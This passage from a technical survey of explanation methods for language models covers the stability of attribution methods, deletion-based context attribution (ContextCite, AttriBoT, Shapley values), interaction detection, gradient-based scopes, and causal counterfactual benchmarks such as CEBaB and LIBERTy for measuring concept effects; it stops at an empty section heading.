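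Later theoretical work tied the stability of some explanations to the smoothness of the model. A model is *smooth* here if its output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that if this holds for nearly all pairs of nearby inputs, then for nearly all such pairs the model's SHAP scores change by at most 2√d·L per unit of change in the input, where d is the number of features and distance is Euclidean. With 100 features, the limit is 20L. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit for a version of LIME that uses continuous perturbations. The limit is the model's steepest gradient divided by twice the spread of the perturbations, so doubling the spread halves it. But with wider perturbations, the explanation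 describes a larger region and is less specific to the one input.

Another response was to build models whose explanations are stable from the start. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed such *self-explaining* networks in 2018 and trained them with a measure much like L(x). But Zheng and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, constructed inputs that greatly changed the explanations but not the outputs. The weakness was in the models' first stage, which turns the raw input into concepts. Training had not made this stage stable.

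A stable explanation method can also be inaccurate. For example, a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on classifiers simple enough that the correct explanations were known. LIME was the least stable of the three, but its explanations were the closest to the correct ones.

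## Deleting parts of the prompt and measuring the change

Prompts to language models are now often much longer than the single sentences that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explained. A prompt may contain a question and a dozen retrieved documents, and a reader may want to know which passages the answer depends on. A simple way to test this is to divide the documents into parts, usually sentences, delete some of them and measure how the probability of the original answer changes. The experimenter gives the model the shortened prompt followed by the original answer and measures that answer's probability, without having the model write a new one.

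### Three ways to score a part

Number the parts from 1 to d, let N be the set of all of them, and write f(S) for the readout when the prompt contains only the parts in the set S. *Leave-one-out* removes one part at a time:

LOOᵢ = f(N) − f(N without i)

Deleting each of a prompt's d parts in turn takes d + 1 model calls, one for the full prompt and one for each shortened version (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024, *AttriBoT*).

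The *Shapley value* comes from Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 on how to divide a group's winnings among its members. Suppose the experimenter starts with none of the parts and adds them in a random order. A part's score is the average change in the readout at the moment when it joins:

φᵢ = Σ [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)] / (d · C(d − 1, |S|))

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain part i. |S| is the number of parts in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size, so each size has the same total weight. The scores always add up to f(N) − f(∅), the difference in f between the full prompt and the prompt with every part deleted. An exact calculation takes 2ᵈ model calls, which is 1,024 for ten sentences and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98. In practice, researchers average over a sample of random orders, which takes about d calls per order.

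A third approach is to delete random sets of parts and fit a linear surrogate model, as LIME does. With an intercept b added, the model is

f̂(v) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if not, and wᵢ is its score. The cost is one call per random deletion, and the experimenter chooses how many to make. Ordinary least squares needs at least d + 1 of them to determine the weights, so it saves nothing over leave-one-out unless the experimenter can assume something more about the weights.

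### Two sentences that state the same answer

Suppose a prompt asks when a bridge opened, and two of its sentences, A and B, each give the year. The readout is 1 if the model gives the right year and 0 if it doesn't. The middle column shows the readout for this prompt, where either sentence is enough. The last column is for a different prompt, in which A says the bridge opened in the same year as the railway station and B says when the station opened, so the model needs both.

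| Sentences in the prompt | Either is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When either of two sentences is enough to raise the readout from 0 to 1, leave-one-out scores both at 0, because the readout stays at 1 whichever one the experimenter deletes. The Shapley value gives each sentence 0.5, its average contribution over the two orders in which the sentences can be added. In each order, the first sentence contributes 1 and the second contributes 0.

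A least-squares fit over all four cases also gives each sentence 0.5. The weight of A is the average readout with A minus the average without it, or 1 − 0.5, and the intercept b is 0.25. The fitted formula therefore predicts 0.25 with neither sentence, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. It is wrong by 0.25 in every case because it can only add up separate effects. The *interaction* measures how far the joint effect departs from that sum:

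f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

The negative sign means that the sentences duplicate each other. When the model needs both sentences, the interaction is +1 and leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 1. But the Shapley values and the fitted weights are still 0.5 each, so you can't tell from them alone whether deleting one sentence would change the answer. Leave-one-out distinguishes these two cases, but it gives two duplicate sentences the same score as two irrelevant ones.

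The Shapley value and the linear fit agree here only because there are two sentences. If five sentences each state the year, each has a Shapley value of 0.2. In a linear fit over all 32 combinations, each weight is 1/16, because a sentence makes a difference only when the other four are missing.

### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the surrogate approach to long prompts. They call the supplied documents the *context* and their parts *sources*, and they mostly use sentences as sources. Once a model has answered a question from a context, ContextCite scores the sentences in four steps:

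1. It draws random versions of the context, or *ablations*, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
2. For each version it computes the probability p of the original response.
3. It converts p to log-odds, because a straight-line formula can predict values outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. It fits a linear formula to the log-odds by *LASSO*, a form of regression that sets most of the weights to zero.

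If gₖ is the log-odds for the k-th of n ablations, LASSO chooses the weights that minimise

(1 / 2n) Σₖ (gₖ − b − Σᵢ wᵢvₖᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The first term is the usual squared error. The second penalizes each nonzero weight in proportion to its size, so a sentence keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01.

LASSO reduces the number of ablations the method needs. In one example, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite fitted its formula with 32 ablations, whereas leave-one-out would have taken 99 calls. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the response. The log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present, and deleting both changed the log-odds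 by close to the sum of their separate effects.

This small number of ablations is enough only if the response relies on few sentences. If k sentences out of d matter, the number of ablations needed grows like k · log d, by a standard result on sparse regression. With k fixed, doubling the context from 98 to 196 sentences raises the number needed by only about 15%. To check whether k is usually small, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. They found few such sentences, even in long contexts. However, this is a leave-one-out count, so it would miss any sentence that has a duplicate.

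The random halving also affects what the scores mean. Out of 98 sentences, about 95% of the ablations keep between 39 and 59, so the formula describes how the model behaves when roughly half the context is missing. LIME instead gives the most weight to versions close to the original. Kernel SHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values by regression, weights each version by

(d − 1) / (C(d, |v|) · |v| · (d − |v|))

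where |v| is the number of sentences kept. This favours versions with nearly all or nearly none of the sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two weightings, the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest had the larger effect on the response, especially when there were few ablations to fit.

ContextCite can also score parts of the context by their effect on a single statement in a response. The readout is then the probability of that statement given the context, the question and the response so far. The same ablations can be reused for every statement. These scores can miss a statement's indirect dependence on the context through earlier statements. Suppose the response is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the birth date from the context may not affect the probability of the second statement, because the model can work out the age from the first.

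### Testing the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. The *top-k log-probability drop* tests whether the highest-scoring sentences matter:

log p(response | full context) − log p(response | context without the k highest-scoring sentences)

The *linear datamodeling score* measures how well the sentences' scores predict the effects of other deletions. The experimenter draws new ablations and, for each one, adds up the scores of the sentences that remain. The linear datamodeling score is Spearman's rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response, so it is 1 if the sums rank all the ablations in the same order as the probabilities do.

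Neither measure resolves the problem with the bridge. When each sentence scores 0.5, the rank correlation over the four cases is about 0.82 whether the model needs just one of the sentences or both. The top-1 drop differs between those two situations, but any method that ranked the same sentence first would get the same value.

The main test used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets:

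| Dataset | Task | Average sentences per context |
|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | Answer a question from a Wikipedia article | 165.8 |
| Hotpot QA | Combine facts from several short documents | 42.0 |
| CNN DailyMail | Summarise a news article | 32.4 |

The rival methods were leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients, and the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the response. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all of them on both measures, and more ablations improved it further. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because it removes each sentence in turn to find the one with the largest effect. Attention came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, which is another reason not to rely on it in general. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B, using two of the datasets, also favoured ContextCite.

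The method predicted the effects of deletions less accurately when the parts were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect the linear formula to fail when many sentences repeat the same information. In the bridge example, if five sentences state the year, a random ablation removes all five only once in 32 tries on average. A set of 32 ablations has a 36% chance of never removing all five, and those ablations would give the regression no evidence that any of the five matters. The researchers advise users to hold back a few ablations and test the fitted formula on them. That is sensible, but a few extra ablations would probably also miss the case where all five sentences are removed.

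### Causing a statement and supporting it

ContextCite looks for the passages that led a model to make a statement, whereas a citation normally points to a passage that supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call these *contributive* and *corroborative* attribution. The two differ when a model misreads its source. If an article says that a company's losses fell and the model writes that its profits fell, no sentence supports the claim, but deleting the misread sentence would make the model less likely to produce it. A sentence may also fully support a statement but score near zero because the model had already learned the fact in training.

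Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the difference to check answers, because an answer is more likely to be wrong if the sentences that caused it don't support it. They tested this on Llama-3-8B's answers to 1,000 questions from Hotpot QA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which pairs Google searches with Wikipedia articles. For each answer, they used 256 model calls to find the highest-scoring sentences. Then they showed the same model only those sentences (for Hotpot QA, the whole documents containing them), asked whether the answer followed, and used the probability of "yes" as a measure of confidence. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the same measure computed with the entire context.

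The second use was to shorten the context. The model first answered from the full context, ContextCite picked the sentences most responsible for that answer, and the model answered again from those sentences alone. Accuracy rose on both datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that the sentences behind a wrong answer can help correct it because a model may find the right passage but misread it because of irrelevant text around it. Shortening the context helps with this kind of error, but not when the model relied on the wrong passage.

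Both experiments used the full context as the baseline. The results show that a short, relevant context helps a model of this size, but they do not show that causal scores are needed to select it. Choosing sentences by their similarity to the question would take less computation, and comparing the two methods directly would show how much the deletions contribute.

### Cheaper leave-one-out

Explaining a response with ContextCite's 32 ablations takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, although a computer can process the ablations in parallel. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's AttriBoT instead uses three main shortcuts to reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires.

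The first is to reuse computation. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the fiftieth sentence doesn't change the activations for the first forty-nine. Storing and reusing these activations saves about half the work in theory and gave a speed-up of about 1.6 times in practice.

AttriBoT can also delete whole paragraphs before it tries single sentences. In a document with ten paragraphs, it might keep the two whose deletion has the largest effect and test only their sentences. This works if the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences, and on HotpotQA the correlation between the two was 0.97.

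Scoring deletions with a smaller model reduces computation the most. The large model writes the response, and a small one from the same family computes how probable that response is after each deletion. Leave-one-out scores from an 8-billion-weight Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-weight one, and scores from a 1-billion-weight model correlated at 0.88. A more careful version uses the small model to discard most of the sentences and the large model to score the rest.

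Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so explaining a response took about a thirtieth as long as generating it. Liu and colleagues tested them on three question-answering datasets, with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as the large models. For each question, they computed the exact leave-one-out scores, identified the sentences with unusually high scores, and measured how near the top each faster method ranked those sentences. In the main comparison, on Llama, AttriBoT gave the best accuracy for a given amount of computation, over a range of several orders of magnitude. It matched ContextCite's accuracy with a small fraction of the computation.

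But this comparison judged methods by how closely they matched exact leave-one-out, while ContextCite estimates the effect of a sentence when about half of the others are missing. In the bridge example, AttriBoT would match exact leave-one-out perfectly by scoring both sentences 0. If the two sentences were in different paragraphs, AttriBoT could discard both paragraphs in its first pass. The correlation of 0.97 suggests that such duplication within paragraphs is uncommon in Hotpot QA, but it may be common in a collection of news reports about one event.

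### Finding interactions

Scoring each part separately also misses relations between parts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. The match between the two mentions supports the verdict, but separate scores for each word can't show this.

Interactions are hard to measure directly because there are so many of them. A context of 98 sentences contains 4,753 pairs and more than 150,000 triples. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) assume that only a few interactions matter. They write the readout as a sum of terms, one for each group of parts, and choose which parts to delete using a pattern from coding theory that lets them identify the few large terms without testing every group. On long inputs, this formula reconstructed the model's outputs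 more accurately than methods that give each part a single score.

*ProxySPEX* (2025), from the same research group, needs far fewer model calls. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues observed that when a large group of parts interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. Decision trees can exploit this structure because each branch tests for one part after another. The researchers fit an ensemble of trees to the results of random deletions, then extracted the interactions from the trees. A single tree that tests for sentence A and then sentence B reproduces the bridge example exactly, which no linear formula can do. ProxySPEX also reconstructed outputs better than single-score methods.

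In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) measure how much each part of the prompt affects another part's score. They treat the score of part i as the payoff of a new game, keep i in the prompt throughout, and calculate the Shapley value of every other part. When either bridge sentence is enough, sentence A has a score of 1 if B is absent and 0.5 if B is present. Its score of 0.5 splits into an effect of its own of 1 and an influence from B of −0.5. When the model needs both sentences, the same 0.5 splits into 0 and +0.5, which distinguishes the two cases.

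The method also works with scores that don't come from deletion, such as gradients. With these scores, the influence of one part on another can differ from the influence in the other direction. In a small model trained to add integers, Baniecki and colleagues found that a number had little effect by itself and that its score came mostly from its interaction with the minus sign in front of it.

### Gradients instead of deletions

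Researchers with access to a model's internals can avoid repeated runs altogether. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, estimate the influence of every token in one backward pass, the calculation that neural networks use in training to find how the output would respond to small changes. Let xₜ be the list of numbers that represents token t when it enters the model, and y the final internal state, from which the model computes its logits. The influence of the token is

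influenceₜ = ‖vᵀJₜ‖, where Jₜ = ∂y / ∂xₜ

The matrix Jₜ describes how y responds to small changes in xₜ, and the vector v selects the aspect of the output to explain. The Semantic Scope sets v to the direction that raises the logit of one chosen word. In an example about political bias, it traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which the whole distribution over next tokens changes fastest, and the Temperature Scope uses the direction that makes the distribution sharper or flatter.

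To test the scores, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. They ran six models with 1 to 4 billion weights on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one in English and one of German–English translation. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on the English passages, the average fall was 1.86 for tokens picked using the Temperature Scope, 1.72 for those picked using the best older gradient method and 0.35 for random tokens.

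The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and in the other, Gemma-3 4B on translation, an older method, integrated gradients, won by 1.34 to 1.20. Many of the margins were small, such as 0.80 to 0.77 for Llama-3.2 3B on translation. The comparison excluded leave-one-out and ContextCite, so it doesn't show how much accuracy one loses by avoiding deletions.

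The Fisher and Temperature Scopes did well even though neither uses the correct word. The researchers think this is because the tokens that most affect the whole distribution are also the ones its likely words depend on. Methods that don't need the correct word are useful when there is no single right continuation, as in translation.

Gradients have the same difficulty with duplicates as leave-one-out. A smooth formula for the bridge example is f = a + b − ab, where a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The derivative with respect to a is 1 − b, and the derivative with respect to b is 1 − a. Both are zero when both sentences are present, so neither sentence appears to matter.

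### Averaging over replacements

Shilpika and colleagues' way of avoiding gaps, by averaging over possible replacements, also gives each token a score. For a prompt P and a response R, it is

log [ p(R | P) / Σ p(R | P with t′ in that place) · B(t′) ]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and B(t′) is the probability of token t′ in that position given the rest of the prompt. A language model only predicts forwards, so B isn't directly available. Shilpika and colleagues obtain it from Bayes' rule, which makes B(t′) proportional to the probability of t′ after the preceding text, multiplied by the probability of the following text once t′ is in place. This takes a great deal of computation, because in principle every position requires a calculation for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary.

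A token that repeats earlier information still gets a score near zero, because the rest of the prompt predicts it and the average consists mostly of the original token. Shilpika and colleagues distinguish these redundant tokens from irrelevant ones by the *entropy* of B, which measures how spread out B is and is low when one token has most of the probability. If the score is near zero and the entropy is low, the rest of the prompt already implies the token. If the entropy is high, the token is hard to predict but has little effect on the response.

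A negative score means that other tokens would have made the response more probable. A 1-billion-weight Llama model gave a confused reply to a prompt that began with "Passage:" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the alternative tokens included the second half of "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the word to "Sentence", the model gave a coherent reply, "The answer is 1997." They tried the method on eight small models and seven prompts, which is enough to illustrate it but not to rank it against other methods.

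### Models that only answer queries

All of these methods need either the model's internals or the probability of a fixed response, and many commercial services provide neither. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use only sampled answers in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. They replace a token with each of several nearest neighbours (tokens with similar numerical representations) and compare the answers before and after, much as in their test for free-text answers. The token's score is the average difference over the neighbours.

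In one example from Rauba and colleagues, a request for legal advice, the answers were sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. An auditor could follow this up by changing only the name. The procedure takes a lot of computation, however. With 50 tokens, five neighbours each and 20 samples per neighbour, it generates 5,000 complete answers. Rauba and colleagues report no benchmark comparisons with other methods, arguing that the task is too new, and rely on examples and tests of the procedure's own settings. Their scores also measure something narrower than the effect of deleting a word, because they only reflect replacing it with close substitutes. A word may therefore score low even if it is essential to the answer, because every close substitute works equally well.

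### Whether deletion gives misleading text

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that the unnatural text left after deletion can be seriously misleading. They repeatedly removed the word that seemed least important to a model's prediction, as long as the prediction stayed the same. The remaining text was often meaningless to people, such as a question reduced to the single word "did", but the models were still highly confident. If a model answers confidently when almost nothing is left, its confidence after a deletion is a poor measure of what the deleted words contributed.

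Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, added that training leaves a model's behaviour on such fragments largely undetermined, so accidental features of training, such as the random starting weights, can influence the scores. Their remedy is to include texts with missing words in the training, so that the model learns how to respond to them. As with Vafa and colleagues' translator, the explanation then describes the adjusted model rather than the original. Researchers also cannot apply this remedy to commercial models that they can only query.

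Deleting whole sentences reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The remaining sentences are still grammatical, and real documents vary in what they include, but a deletion can change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence removes the fact that Charlie lives in New York, but it also makes "he" refer to John, so John becomes the one who sometimes visits San Francisco. The second sentence's score combines both effects.

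Good results on ContextCite's two measures don't answer the objection either, because both measures also delete sentences. If the model reacts strangely to gaps, scores that predict those reactions will do well. The experiment on shortening the context is more reassuring, because Llama-3-8B answered more accurately from a few selected sentences than from the full text. Contexts with most of their sentences missing therefore can't have confused it much on those tasks. For a particular prompt, the experimenter can replace an important sentence with a natural one that leaves out the relevant fact and check whether the effect is similar.

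### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) raises a more general objection. It proves that a large class of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about a model, such as whether its output would rise or fall if one feature of the input increased slightly.

The theorem has three main conditions. First, the method must be *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. Second, it must be *linear*, meaning that if a model is the sum of two simpler models, its scores are the sums of theirs. Third, the range of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave very differently near the input and far from it, as neural networks can. SHAP and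 integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

When a model has a single feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline inputs. Two models can have the same value at x and the same average even if one is rising at x and the other is falling. They get the same score, so we can't tell from the score which direction a model is moving. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend the argument to many features.

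The bridge example is a simple case of this for deletions. The Shapley values are the same whether the model needs only one of the sentences or both, so one can't tell from them what would happen if the experimenter deleted only A. They are still correct measures of the average effect of adding each sentence in a random order. The theorem limits what one can infer from the scores without further knowledge of the model. Someone who knows the interactions are small can infer much more.

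The theorem doesn't apply to leave-one-out because leave-one-out isn't complete. Its scores for two duplicate sentences add up to 0, although deleting both lowers the readout by 1. The theorem doesn't apply to ContextCite either, because the LASSO penalty makes its scores nonlinear. Being outside the theorem doesn't make either method generally reliable, as the bridge example shows.

The theorem also does not limit direct tests. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model on inputs that would answer it. Testing whether an answer stays the same without sentences A and B takes one extra call to the model. Testing whether any pair of sentences is jointly responsible for the answer could take 4,753 calls for a context of 98 sentences, and attribution scores can help decide which pairs to try first. Two duplicate sentences with leave-one-out scores of 0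 would rank last, so the experimenter should also try pairs that state the same fact.

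## Rewriting a text to change one concept

Deleting a sentence shows what that sentence contributed to an answer, but an employer who screens CVs with a language model usually wants to know whether an attribute such as the applicant's gender or education affects the score. A CV may reveal the applicant's gender through her first name, a pronoun in a quoted reference and the name of her school, so deleting any one of these leaves the other two. Researchers call such an attribute a *concept*, because a text can express it in many different words. To measure its effect, they rewrite the text to change the attribute and compare the model's predictions for the two versions.

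### What else should change

If a rewritten CV gives a master's degree to an applicant who left school at 18, her work experience may have to change too. Her age should stay the same, because taking a degree would not have changed her date of birth.

To decide such cases, one needs a causal model of the attributes. In LIBERTy, the dataset by Toker and colleagues that includes generated CVs, the attributes depend on each other as follows:

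| Attribute | Depends on |
|---|---|
| Education | Race, gender, age |
| Work experience | Age, education |
| Socioeconomic status | Age, education |
| Volunteering | Education, socioeconomic status |
| Certificates | Education, work experience |
| Quality of the applicant | Education, work experience, volunteering, certificates |

Work experience is a *mediator* of the effect of education, because education affects work experience, which in turn affects the applicant's quality and the text of the CV. Age is a *confounder*, because it affects both education and work experience. These roles depend on which concept the experimenter changes. If the experimenter changes certificates instead of education, work experience is a confounder.

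A confounder has to keep its value, or its own effect gets mixed into the comparison. Mediators should change if the experimenter wants the *total effect* of education, including its effect through work experience, and stay fixed if the experimenter wants only the *direct effect*. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) also warn about *colliders*, variables that both the concept and the outcome affect. Holding a collider fixed can create a link between the two that doesn't otherwise exist.

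Write f(X) for the model's prediction on a text X, and do(C = c) for setting concept C to the value c. The *average concept effect* of changing C from c to c′ is

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where E is the average over all the texts that the causal model could produce. The *individual concept effect* applies to one text x, which arose from particular noise values u:

E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

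The prediction f(X) is usually a list of probabilities, one for each label, so both effects are also lists. The average effect can be small even when individual effects are large. For example, a model that favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs could have an average gender effect of zero.

A simpler calculation subtracts the average prediction for applicants without a master's degree from the average for those with one. The difference is an association, and it would include some of the effect of age, because older applicants in the model above tend to have both more education and more experience.

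### Earlier ways of changing a concept

Around 2020, researchers began to pay people to edit texts slightly so that the correct label changed. Gat and colleagues describe this as accurate but expensive. Automatic editors followed in 2021. Polyjuice generated varied rewrites of a sentence, and MiCE searched for a small edit that would change a classifier's prediction. To measure a concept's effect, researchers instead start with the edit and observe how the output changes. Gat and colleagues regard the automatic edits of this period as simple local changes, which are of limited use for a concept that runs through a whole text.

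CausaLM (Feder and colleagues, 2021) changes the model's internal representation of a text instead of rewriting the text. Extra training removes information about the chosen concept from the representation, while a second training task preserves information about a likely confounder. A classifier is then trained on the new representation, and the estimated effect of the concept is the difference between its prediction and the original one. CausaLM can only remove a concept, so it can't estimate the effect of changing bad food to good food. It also requires training another model, whose behaviour may differ from the original's for reasons other than the missing concept.

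Both limits come from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a dataset for testing such methods. The researchers started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or absent. In their example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. When the review is edited to call the lobster terrible, the rating falls from four stars to two. The dataset has 15,089 texts, each rated by five people. In 99% of the edits, most of the raters agreed that the aspect now had the intended value.

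The dataset lets researchers compare a concept's effect on a model with its effect on human readers. One model tested was BERT, an early Google language model trained here to rate reviews. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by an average of 1.84 stars and BERT's predicted rating by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, so BERT gave service more weight than people did.

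Abraham and colleagues then tested how well existing explanation methods, including CausaLM, could estimate these effects without seeing the edited reviews. A simple baseline called *matching* did best overall at estimating both the effects' direction and size. It looks for a different real review whose four aspects have the values that the edited review should have, and uses the model's prediction for that review.

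Gat and colleagues returned to rewriting, but had a large language model do it. They prompted it with the concept to change and the confounders to keep. On the restaurant reviews, the rewritten texts gave better estimates than matching did, although matching was up to 1,000 times faster. By 2023, asking a language model for the counterfactual text looked like the best method for anyone who could accept the slower speed.

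### LIBERTy and the counterfactual of one CV

A human editor who changes the food in a review has to guess how the diner would have written it. Toker and colleagues wanted counterfactuals that follow from known equations instead, so they generated the original texts themselves. LIBERTy contains three datasets, with texts of 310 to 350 words on average:

- **Workplace violence:** interviews between a nurse and a personnel officer. The model predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence.
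- **Disease detection:** posts by patients who describe their symptoms. The model chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza.
- **CV screening:** personal statements by job applicants. The model sorts the applicants into three levels of quality.

One of the published CVs belongs to a 41-year-old Black woman who left education after high school, has nine years of experience and comes from a low socioeconomic background. The equations code Black as 0, female as 0 and her age group as 1. The table below shows what the equations would give if she had a master's degree. The equations come from the paper, but the noise values are invented. Each result is rounded and kept within the attribute's range.

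| Attribute | Equation | Noise | Original | With a master's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise | 0.0 | 0.4 → 0, high school | set to 2 |
| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1, 6–10 years | 1.6 → 2, 11–25 years |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + noise | 0.1 | 0.35 → 0, low | 1.25 → 1, medium |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + noise | −0.3 | −0.3 → 0, no | 0.4 → 0, no |
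| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise | 0.1 | 0.25 → 0, no | 0.7 → 1, yes |
| Quality | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise | 0.1 | 0.4 → 0, not recommended | 1.6 → 2, recommended |

These are the usual three steps for computing a counterfactual, which Judea Pearl calls *abduction* (inferring the noise), *action* (here, setting education to 2) and *prediction* (recomputing the rest). Her work experience, socioeconomic status and certificates all change, and her quality rises by two levels, which is the total effect of education on her quality. If those three attributes had kept their old values, her quality would have risen by one level, to 1.0, which is the direct effect.

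Abduction is easy in LIBERTy because LIBERTy recorded the noise when it generated the case. With a real CV, even someone who knew the equations could only narrow down the noise value. The applicant's original experience fits any value between 0 and 1, but her experience rises to 11–25 years in the counterfactual only if the value is at least 0.4.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, writes the text from the list of attributes, but not from the quality label. The fixed persona supplies details such as the applicant's reasons for choosing the job, and the fixed template sets the order and style of the statement. Toker and colleagues run GPT-4o at temperature zero. This matters because random sampling could produce a completely different story for the counterfactual, making it impossible to tell how much of the change came from the concept. The persona and template add variety, since without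 them GPT-4o at temperature zero would write the same generic statement for every applicant with the same attributes.

Even so, the two texts differ in more than the attributes. In the published example, the only listed attribute that changes is the woman's socioeconomic status, from low to medium. Yet the new statement also says that she has increased client engagement and taken opportunities to lead teams. Formally, these added achievements are part of the effect, since GPT-4o wrote them in response to the changed attribute. But an employer who asks whether a model discriminates by social background doesn't want the answer to include the effect of extra achievements. Such differences may partly cancel out in an average over many CVs, but they remain in each individual effect.

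Thirteen people checked samples of the data and rated how plausibly the same person could have written each counterfactual in a parallel world. The average rating was 4.44 out of 5. The CVs scored lowest, at 4.07, and expressed only 84.7% of the intended attributes, against 97.9% for the interviews and 100% for the patients' posts. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive attributes more heavily.

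### How well the explanation methods did

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights on 1,500 examples from each dataset, and gave Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o only instructions. Five of the explanation methods use matching. They search a set of texts for cases where the concept already has the desired value, and average the model's predictions for the three closest. These five methods differ in how they measure closeness.

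The first measure of success is *error distance*, which is 0 for a perfect explanation. It is the average of three distances between the estimated effect and the effect calculated from the LIBERTy counterfactual. Both effects are lists of numbers. One distance compares only their direction, another compares only their magnitude, and the third compares both.

The second measure is *order-faithfulness*. Suppose changing an applicant's education raises the probability of "recommended" more than changing her age does. An explanation should rank the two changes in the same order. Order-faithfulness is the share of such comparisons that the explanation gets right, across all pairs of changes and all labels. It suits methods whose scores have no fixed scale.

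| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by the representations of a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted probabilities of the other concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted values of the other concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by the representations of a model not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
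| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the model's representations (diseases only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The eighth method, ConceptShap, calculates Shapley values for concepts and ranks the concepts only for a whole dataset. Its rankings were much less accurate than those of the best of the matching methods.

The best method measures closeness with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same labels as the models it explains, an advantage that may not carry over to other models. Its error distance was 0.16 when the explained model was also a trained DeBERTa, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on CVs, the written counterfactuals had a lower error distance than the best matching method (0.43 against 0.50), but also lower order-faithfulness (0.60 against 0.65).

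### Why the written counterfactuals did badly

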